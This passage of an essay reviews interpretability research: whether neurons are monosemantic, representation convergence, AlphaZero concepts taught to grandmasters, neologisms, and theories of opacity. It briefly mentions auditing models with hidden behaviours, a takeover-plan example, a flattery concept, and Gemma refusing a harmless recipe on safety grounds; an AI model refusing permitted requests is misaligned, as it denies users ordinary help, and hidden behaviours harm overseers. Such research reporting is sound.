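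The other famous example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2020 Cammarata and his colleagues thought that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of this kind. This is a serious point against superposition in InceptionV1, because storage that nothing retrieves would be useless, but it doesn't rule out superposition in other networks.

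### Offshoots instead of arbitrary packing

Cammarata proposes an alternative he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires offshoots, as a branch sprouts smaller branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is a small extension of the one before, but a person who saw only the end result would find two unrelated meanings.

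If superposition is the explanation, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron, whereas Cammarata's explanation implies that its neurons should cover broader categories. He trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller networks' neurons cover broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars.

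He also blames the old network's design for much of the difficulty in interpreting it. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Later changes to the architecture, meant to help deep layers learn, also made those layers interpretable. In a network with those changes but the same size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He then retrained the original design and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and they too seemed to be growing into neighbouring territory.

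The comparison across sizes is probably the best evidence in the essay, since superposition predicts the opposite. But Cammarata expected a particular pattern and judged for himself which meanings were neighbours. With enough imagination, a person can connect almost any two things in a few steps. The claim would be stronger if someone who saw only the early stages of a neuron's growth could predict its later offshoots.

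### What the 90% counts

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand roughly another 2–4%.

In many current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums. It passes the first, called the gate, through a smooth version of ReLU and multiplies the result by the second. If the result is 3, the neuron's activation is 6 when the second sum is 2 and −6 when the second sum is −2. The strongly positive and strongly negative ends of the neuron's range are called its poles, and each can have its own function.

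If 90% of poles have one main job and the poles are independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs might differ. This matters less when reading a circuit, because the sign of the activation shows which pole is in use. But a statement such as "this neuron stands for Colorado" may describe only half of what the neuron does.

The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include sea voyages in general and other technology of that era, such as steam engines. Including weaker activations tends to add related things like these. The tools also wrongly reported unrelated jobs for the same neuron because they used only the preceding text, and often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". In samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary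 mixtures when he considered strong activations. He warns that these samples were small and that no single score deserves much weight.

### Why the rise from 1.7% is misleading

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model were interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that this figure isn't directly comparable to the new 90%.

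The two projects studied different models. The 2023 project used GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, and Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. It also scored whole neurons instead of poles. Most importantly, it applied a different standard. A language model wrote a label for each neuron, then used the label to simulate the neuron's activations on pieces of text. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the simulation was close enough to the real activations. The label "*Titanic*" might fail this test if the neuron often responds weakly to steam engines, but the same neuron would pass an audit of whether its strong activations have one main job.

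Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model hasn't changed since 2023, so the whole increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. We can't tell from the figures how much each contributed, and only the improvement in tools is progress in understanding the network.

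### The replies

Some early reactions were ecstatic. A well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but, as IBTimes UK quotes him, "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

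Cammarata counts the "iy" neuron's response to "do it yourself" as an offshoot of one job, while a stricter judge would count two jobs. Cammarata replies that the count matters less than why the meanings share a neuron. He is right if the aim is to decide whether networks group meanings arbitrarily. But an investigator who wants to predict when the neuron will be active has to know about "do it yourself" under either count, and a history that connects it to "iy" doesn't make it easier to find.

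Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what each neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. An ordinary case makes the same point. If one neuron detects V shapes and another detects fur, "cat" is a combination of the two, and nobody will find it by reading either label. (Whether known parts add up to an understood whole is a separate question from whether each part has one meaning.)

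One observer quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz listed Leo Gao, who argues for aiming at full understanding, among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine". The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded with a sceptical parable. Mowshowitz interprets this response as a sign that Yudkowsky is only slightly less pessimistic about the risk of catastrophe. Mowshowitz himself considers the essay an important update about how language models work, but sees no reason in it to think that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

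### The technical paper

When the essay appeared, sceptics asked people to wait for a promised technical paper. Goodfire published that paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. The paper, which Cammarata co-wrote, studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It tests whether neurons are sparse, whether they have few functions, and whether a written description can predict their behaviour.

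First, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's "experts" (groups of neurons, only some of which the model uses for each token) during each pass. The model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%. The researchers call the effect modest, and it is surprisingly small for so many activations, but it isn't negligible. If error scales as training computation to the power of −0.05, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training the model with a little over half as much computation. The weak activations, which are the hardest to describe, evidently contribute to the model's predictions.

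Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron each time it activated and which later neurons used its output. They grouped activations with similar routes into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This partly answers Nanda's objection about loose definitions, because it groups a neuron's activations by what the network does with them instead of by whether a person finds them related. However, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

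Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Even at that accuracy, most of the passages it flagged could be wrong if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1% of 10,000 passages, and the second model makes errors at the same rate on both kinds of passage. It would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in six would be right. The test was also easier because it used random text. For a Colorado neuron, passages about Utah would be much harder to rule out.

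Another test measured how much of a neuron's function its description captures. The researchers removed the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also use descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. This success at predicting new inputs resembles that of the artificial curves researchers once drew for InceptionV1's curve detectors. But text written to fit a description can't reveal what the description omits, since an agent told only that a neuron responds to Colorado would have no reason to test it with text about tornadoes.

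### Looking at what a neuron adds

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so work from elsewhere is especially valuable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied neurons by their outputs. Most earlier studies labelled a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it contributes its activation multiplied by a vector that is the same for every input. Unrelated inputs might therefore activate a neuron because they call for the same output.

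One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in texts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in texts about the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks arbitrary if judged only by its inputs, and an existing automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, as Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have expected. But those neurons can still be interpreted, because they generally represent concepts related to the fact.

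These results support Cammarata's general picture on a different model, although they don't repeat his audit. They also depend on the J-lens, which covers only single-token concepts, so the count might miss a second contribution that takes several tokens to express.

Even if single neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression in the residual stream, the running vector that carries information from layer to layer and that every neuron writes into. Suppose a model has 60 layers of 10,000 neurons each and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers. The contributions of 600,000 neurons then have to share 4,000 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. Linsefors doesn't expect the same compression in the neurons themselves, partly because interference everywhere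 would create too much noise. Her post relies more on arguments than on new measurements, but if she is right, the example of five features in two numbers is a fair model of the stream but not of the neurons.

### Tests that would decide it

The dispute so far has been about how to describe neurons after seeing what activates them. Fixing the labels first and then testing them on inputs that weren't used to write them would be more informative. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, stresses that people originally wanted interpretability because models can behave unexpectedly outside familiar situations. A label that works on ordinary web text may not work in unfamiliar situations.

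A fair test would draw neurons at random from every layer and report results for all of them, including those that nobody could label. The labels would have to predict weak activations as well as strong ones, and separate true cases from near misses such as Colorado and Utah. Investigators would also write down in advance how the model's output should change if they switched each neuron off or reversed its sign. They would then run the same procedure on random directions and on a model with random weights, since sparse autoencoders did suspiciously well on such a model. If neurons in a trained model scored far above both, the result would support Cammarata's view, because the test could have gone against it. If the labels held up for strong activations but failed elsewhere, Nanda's complaint about a loose definition would be justified.

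Neurons can also be tested on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their labels and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to a model's activations steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in retrained models. Readable neurons would have the greatest advantage over classifiers in this last task, because a classifier has to be trained for a known problem and the auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for.

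## Are the concepts ones that people have or can learn?

A part of a network can have one consistent meaning that no person has a word for. Labels such as "V shape" and "Colorado" were available because people already had those concepts. A network might use concepts that people lack but could learn, as a beginner at chess learns to see a fork. Or it might rely on distinctions that nobody could learn to draw. One network could use all three kinds of concept in different places, so we need evidence of how common each kind is.

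### Whether different learners settle on the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has championed, gives a reason to expect networks to learn familiar concepts. According to this hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so very different learners will settle on the same ones. For example, the path of each molecule in a sealed flask of gas makes almost no difference to anything outside the flask, but the temperature and pressure determine whether the flask burns someone's hand or bursts. A system that has to predict what the flask will do would therefore benefit from representing its temperature, and would gain very little from tracking molecules. If the concepts of tree and chair are similarly useful for prediction, a network should learn them too. The argument is weaker for a concept such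 as rudeness, which depends on what people care about.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the same statistical picture of reality.

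Researchers test this by comparing which items each network places close together. They can't compare vectors number by number, since each network has its own coordinates. For example, they might give two networks the same 1,000 items, list each item's ten nearest neighbours in both, and calculate the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Unrelated networks would score about 1%.

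A high score still leaves room for large differences. Suppose two networks each represent six things by a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 5 | 6 |

Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so a comparison that uses one neighbour per item gives a score of 100%. But network A puts animals near vehicles, while network B puts animals near fruit. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, is about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

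The latest tests give conflicting results about which kind of similarity grows with model size. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual scores overstate how similar large models are. One reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the larger pair has more chances of a high score by luck. They corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the upward trend mostly disappeared for CKA and similar measures but remained for measures that compare each item's nearest neighbours. Larger models were more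 alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA, because it was applied to the maximum over layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. They also point out that neighbour overlap is one of the weaker criteria for similarity, while the hypothesis is that similarity holds under one of the strongest.

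Some of the similarity does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones. Among the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Two models can therefore represent a question similarly but work on it differently. Model stitching, a stricter test, joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) recommends it because it tests whether one network can use the other's representations.

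Networks could all converge on the same representations without those representations matching people's. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation, and calls for tests of what the representations do in the system as a whole. Looking for human concepts inside a network is a more direct way to find out whether people can understand it.

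Chess is a good test case because players have named many of its concepts. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. However, AlphaZero and human players share the rules and the aim of winning, and learners outside games may not have as much in common.

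*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers managed only 50–65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien, but those layers might instead have discarded information that was no longer needed. Either way, human concepts describe this network less well as it gets closer to choosing a move.

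### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human chess players lack and teach them to some of the world's best players. They first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games don't, by counting how many independent directions the network's activations span across 17,184 positions. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. This 5% difference suggests that AlphaZero's games do contain something extra, although a direction isn't necessarily a concept.

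AlphaZero combines a network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that tries out possible continuations. To find a concept, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and z⁻ the activation in a rejected one. Among the vectors that do this, they chose the one with the smallest total size of entries, which pushes most entries to zero. Suppose that activations consist of three numbers, that the preferred line produces (2, 1, 0) and then (3, 1, 1), and that the rejected line produces (1, 1, 2) and then (1, 2, 1). The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one, so it separates them using a single entry. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece,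 the inequality is reversed. The researchers also included rejected lines that branch off later, which makes it less likely that a vector mixes several ideas.

The starting positions came from games in which two versions of AlphaZero selected different moves as best. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero therefore probably learned the concepts from these positions late in training.

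The next two filters removed about 98% of the vectors. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected positions that fit each vector and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They then tested this student on positions it hadn't seen and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions found in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

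The students in the final test were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In phase 1, each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles along with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept, or told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

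| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. For eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the average gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is still decent evidence of improvement, but far from overwhelming.

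It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because its sample was small, and acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. They also note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may only have prompted the players to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A control group that studied equally strange moves from unrelated concepts would have helped to rule this out, but the study made that kind of comparison only for the student networks.

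One puzzle shows how hard the concepts are to put into words. The grandmaster played a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The sacrifice works only because the advanced pawn has weakened Black's king; otherwise White would be losing. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but say that this may not capture it fully and that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterward. If that was learning, he learned to use a concept that nobody could fully define, which fits the Dreyfus brothers' description of expertise in general.

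The study is good evidence that people can learn some machine concepts. It can't establish what share they can learn, because the researchers tested only concepts that another network had learned easily, and only on players at the limit of human ability.

### Giving machine concepts names

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for concepts like these, arguing that familiar labels encourage people to see familiar concepts. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded readers that what the neuron tracks probably differs from what they mean by sentiment. One objection is that a long description in ordinary words would work just as well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description might be possible,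 but reply that people can reuse and combine a short word, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also accept that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, researchers had Google's Gemma model score its own answers and trained a word to favour the ones it scored highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, the answer was effusive. When they asked for the opposite, Gemma refused to give a recipe, on safety grounds. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. A person could learn something about Gemma's standards from this, although the effect on its scores was modest, at 3.8 for good answers and 3.2 for bad ones.

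Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, using a word moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the behaviour in the training examples. They then asked Gemma questions about what each word meant and had another model summarise the replies. Using the summary instead of the word moved Gemma's behaviour 83% of the way, so Gemma's descriptions captured much of what the words did.

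Other descriptions worked for models but made no sense to people. When asked for synonyms of a word that meant "in a single sentence", Gemma suggested "lack". Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. People can memorise that "lack" shortens answers, but this wouldn't help them predict the next such word.

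Most of these experiments taught human concepts to a model, and they measured how the words affected models, not what people learned. But one word, which stood for answers that a stronger model would consider more probable, was closer to a machine concept. The model gave such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained that word, compared with 28% when it contained examples instead. Someone could use the word successfully without any idea what those answers have in common.

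### Patterns nobody can see

Some unfamiliar cues are easy to understand once someone points them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions image classifiers that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them. Other cues may be too faint for anyone to see.

Suppose that pictures of two kinds of object have 10,000 pixels each, and that the brightness of each pixel varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In the first kind, each pixel is on average 0.05 brighter or darker than normal, in a fixed pattern. The second kind has the reverse pattern, and the kinds are otherwise the same. A person would see only noise, and no single pixel is much help in telling the kinds apart. But a network can add up how much brighter than normal each pixel is, reversing the sign for pixels that tend to be darker in the first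 kind. If the pixels vary independently, the total averages 500 for the first kind and −500 for the second, with a standard deviation of only 100, so the network will almost never be wrong.

Such a network is also easy to fool. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the right direction moves the total by 1,000, which is enough to reverse the answer. Each change is a tenth of the pixel's normal variation, so the picture looks the same. An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a mistake.

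In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that real image classifiers use predictive patterns of this kind. They altered pictures imperceptibly until a classifier mislabelled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new classifier did much better than chance on unaltered pictures, so the imperceptible changes must have contained real information about the classes.

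Related cases have since appeared in language models. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that nobody yet knows how to reason about why. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that text with no apparent meaning to people can pass concepts between models of the same family. Because this effect is limited to related models, it may reflect quirks they share, whereas the invisible patterns in photographs give a classifier information about the objects.

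A more practical example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, something people cannot do unaided. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) calls this an unlearnable discovery because it has not yet given people new intuitions, whereas the ideas of AlphaZero and the Go program AlphaGo have. "Unlearnable" may be premature, since the lack of new intuitions so far does not mean that attempts to teach them have failed.

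### Concepts that need a computer or an equation

People also can't see infrared light, but they understand it well. They could understand the pattern in the 10,000 pixels just as well. Someone who knew the pattern could write a short program to calculate the total, predict the network's answer for a new picture, and work out which changes would reverse it. They would understand the network in the sense that they could predict and control it, even if the pictures still looked like noise to them. Similarly, people need trigonometry to follow the method of the network that adds numbers on a circle.

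The program doesn't explain why the pattern goes with one kind of object. Physics explains why warm things give off infrared light. If all the pictures of one kind came from a camera with a faulty sensor, that would explain the pattern too, and a person who knew this would also know not to trust the network with pictures from another camera. It therefore seems wrong to require that people perceive a distinction to understand it, and knowing what produces the distinction matters more.

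An instrument helps people understand a network only if it is easier to understand than the network. A biologist who runs AlphaFold gets a useful prediction but learns little about what AlphaFold has picked up from the sequence. If the only way to draw a distinction is to run the network that draws it, people can use the network without understanding it any better. The exact descriptions that Smolensky placed below the level of everyday concepts would also help people only if they were simple enough. A programmer can work with a sum over pixels, but a list of a million unrelated adjustments would be unusable even if every entry were clear.

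### Testing what people have learned

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a simple test of whether a person has learned a machine concept. The person learns about the concept, perhaps by talking to the model, and then predicts whether it applies to new inputs. Researchers compare these predictions with the model's classifications.

Experiments of this kind have had mixed results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes one from 2018, by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, in which participants couldn't reliably work out a relational concept from examples alone, but could apply it to new cases when given a symbolic definition that a program had learned. The grandmasters, by contrast, apparently learned from examples of concepts that nobody could define, so the best way to teach may depend on the concept and the student. *Ultra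 Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared people who studied electrical circuits on their own, with machine-generated explanations, or with short explanations by experts. It then tested whether they could apply a strategy for choosing informative examples to two related subjects. It concluded that explanations from language models are not yet enough to teach people to do this.

An experiment could settle how many of a network's concepts people can learn if it drew the concepts at random, without first discarding nearly all of them. One group would study examples of a concept, and another would study equally difficult examples of something else. Both groups would then judge new cases, including near misses and unfamiliar kinds of input. Researchers would also have to suppress each concept inside the network and check that the network's answers change as expected, because the network may not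 use a vector even if that vector separates good lines of play from bad ones.

Trying to teach people a concept could show that they can learn it, but not that they can't, because someone may later find a better way to present it, as happened with the networks that multiply numbers.

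## Can a true explanation be short enough to grasp, and is there only one?

Even if every part of a network had one meaning, and people could learn all those meanings, there might be too many to hold in mind at once. Two investigators might also give different accounts of how the parts work together and find nothing in the network that favors one over the other.

### Opacity as a problem of quantity

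In a 2009 article on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque if a scientist can't possibly know all the factors that bear on whether it justifies a claim. A climate simulation, for example, takes billions of steps, and a person could check any one of them but never all. This opacity depends on the person as well as the process, since someone with unlimited time could check the whole simulation.

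Jenna Burrell described a similar problem in machine learning in 2016. She wrote that people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely have a concrete sense of how or why the inputs led to it. She attributed part of the difficulty to a mismatch between optimisation in many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. A training procedure can use ten thousand weak clues at once, far more than the few a person can weigh.

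In 2022, Florian Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity in neural networks. How-opacity means not knowing how training changes the network in response to data, and what-opacity means not knowing what the network has learned. A physicist might know every detail of the training procedure and still not know which property of a particle collision the network recognises. Boge thinks what-opacity is unique to deep neural networks. Søgaard doubts this, because people make much the same complaint about other learning methods.

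### Søgaard's test

Søgaard wanted to know which properties of neural networks are enough to make a model opaque. He considered five that nearly all networks share: they are large, they calculate with continuous numbers, they are nonlinear, they use hidden variables with no defined meaning, and they learn from small batches of examples in sequence. His test is to take a small model that people already understand, add one of these properties, and see whether the model becomes opaque.

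He applies the test to two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, its outputs follow from its inputs. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its parameters resulted from the training data.

Size alone is enough for inference-opacity, since no reader could follow a decision tree with millions of nested if-statements. Søgaard argues that size is a problem even for a simple model called Naive Bayes, which in effect gives each word in a film review its own weight and adds the weights up. A reader can check the words one at a time and can follow "these eight words outweigh these four words", but a long enough review contains more relevant words than anyone can hold in short-term memory.

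Continuity and nonlinearity alone do not make a model incomprehensible, since people understand small Naive Bayes models, which use continuous numbers, and small decision trees, which are nonlinear. People can also follow two nonlinear steps in a row. In one of Søgaard's examples, the first step turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30. The second multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if that result is above 15. Together they leave numbers up to 15 unchanged, turn x into 4x + 3 if it is above 15 but no more than 30, and turn it into 12x + 19 if it is above 30. A long chain of such steps would be hard to follow, but he would attribute that to its length. Hidden variables alone do not make a model incomprehensible either, because people cope well with compound quantities such as mass, which is volume times density.

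Søgaard blames training-opacity on learning from examples in sequence. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example. If the examples are 8 and then 0, the weight ends at 2. If they are 0 and then 8, it ends at 4. Nobody can explain the final weight without knowing the order, and developers often don't keep a record of it. (Some algorithms learn in sequence but guarantee the same result in any order, and he exempts those.)

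The test is convincing against the common claim that nonlinearity alone makes networks incomprehensible, but its conclusion about size needs a qualification. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves reaches any answer in about 20 questions, so a person can follow each decision without grasping the whole tree. A dense network of similar size uses nearly all its weights for every answer. Søgaard's definition covers both because it concerns outputs in general, but an applicant contesting a single refusal would be much better off with the tree.

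The test also starts from models whose inputs have names, such as colours and words. If a model combined two unlabelled sensor readings, a reader could do the arithmetic in seconds but still not know what the model responds to. This case resembles Boge's what-opacity and may be an exception to Søgaard's "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque. Søgaard accepts that he has no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity.

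One of his own objections also applies to his verdict on training. The weight of 2 is easy to explain if someone writes down the order of the two examples. A complete record would not help people understand a model trained on trillions of tokens, but the obstacle there is again the quantity.

Counting weights is a poor way to estimate how long an explanation has to be, however. A formula with only five fitted numbers almost exactly reproduces the scores of the network that adds numbers on a circle. Søgaard therefore compares explaining a network to summarising a book, where a shorter summary has to leave out more. He suggests looking for the approximation that minimises

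disagreement with the network + λ × number of parameters

where λ is the price of length. Suppose that, on 1,000 test inputs, a list of 5 rules disagrees with the network 80 times, a list of 50 rules 20 times, and a list of 5,000 rules once. Counting each rule as one parameter, the totals for λ = 1 are 85, 70 and 5,001, so the list of 50 is best. A reader in a hurry might set λ to 10, which favours the list of 5, and a safety inspector might set it to 0.001, which favours the list of 5,000. The formula makes the choice explicit, but it can't guarantee that any list is both short enough to read and accurate enough to use.

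### Whether capable systems can be compressed

Some researchers expect that no accurate summary of an advanced AI system will be short enough for people to grasp. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims that it is impossible for advanced systems to accurately explain some of their decisions, and for people to understand some of the explanations the systems could give. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he suggests measuring an algorithm by the minimum intelligence needed to design or understand it, separately from the time and memory it uses.

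A counting argument gives this pessimism some support. A rule that sorts objects into two classes by 20 yes-or-no properties has to cover 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of object, so there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules. Fifty pages of text, with 3,000 characters per page and 100 possible symbols for each character, allow fewer than 2 to the power of 1,000,000 descriptions. So almost none of the rules can be described completely in fifty pages.

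But nearly all of those rules are as irregular as a list of coin tosses. No network could learn one from a sample, because the labels in the sample would give no information about the labels of other inputs. A network that succeeds on new inputs must have learned some regularity, which an explanation can use too. The explanation might still be enormous, so this reply doesn't show how far a capable network can be compressed.

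Yampolskiy's definition of an explanation is also strict. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible, so an account that omits even a trivial influence would not count. People who accept partial explanations can agree with him that complete ones are unattainable. As for his proposed measure, understanding an algorithm may take less intelligence than designing it. Investigators could recognise the addition network's method without anyone having invented it first.

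Hendrycks and Hiscott made a related criticism in their 2025 AI Frontiers essay on the "misguided quest" for mechanistic interpretability. They called the programme reductionist because it tries to understand a complex system through its smallest parts. The sizes involved make this criticism easy to understand. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, while ten pages of text take up about 30 kilobytes. A ten-page explanation would have to be nearly 70 million times smaller than the network.

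Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because mechanistic explanations don't have to favour the lowest level. An account that divides a model into a dozen large components and describes how they affect one another would be mechanistic without mentioning any weights. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't show that such an account would predict a language model's behaviour well.

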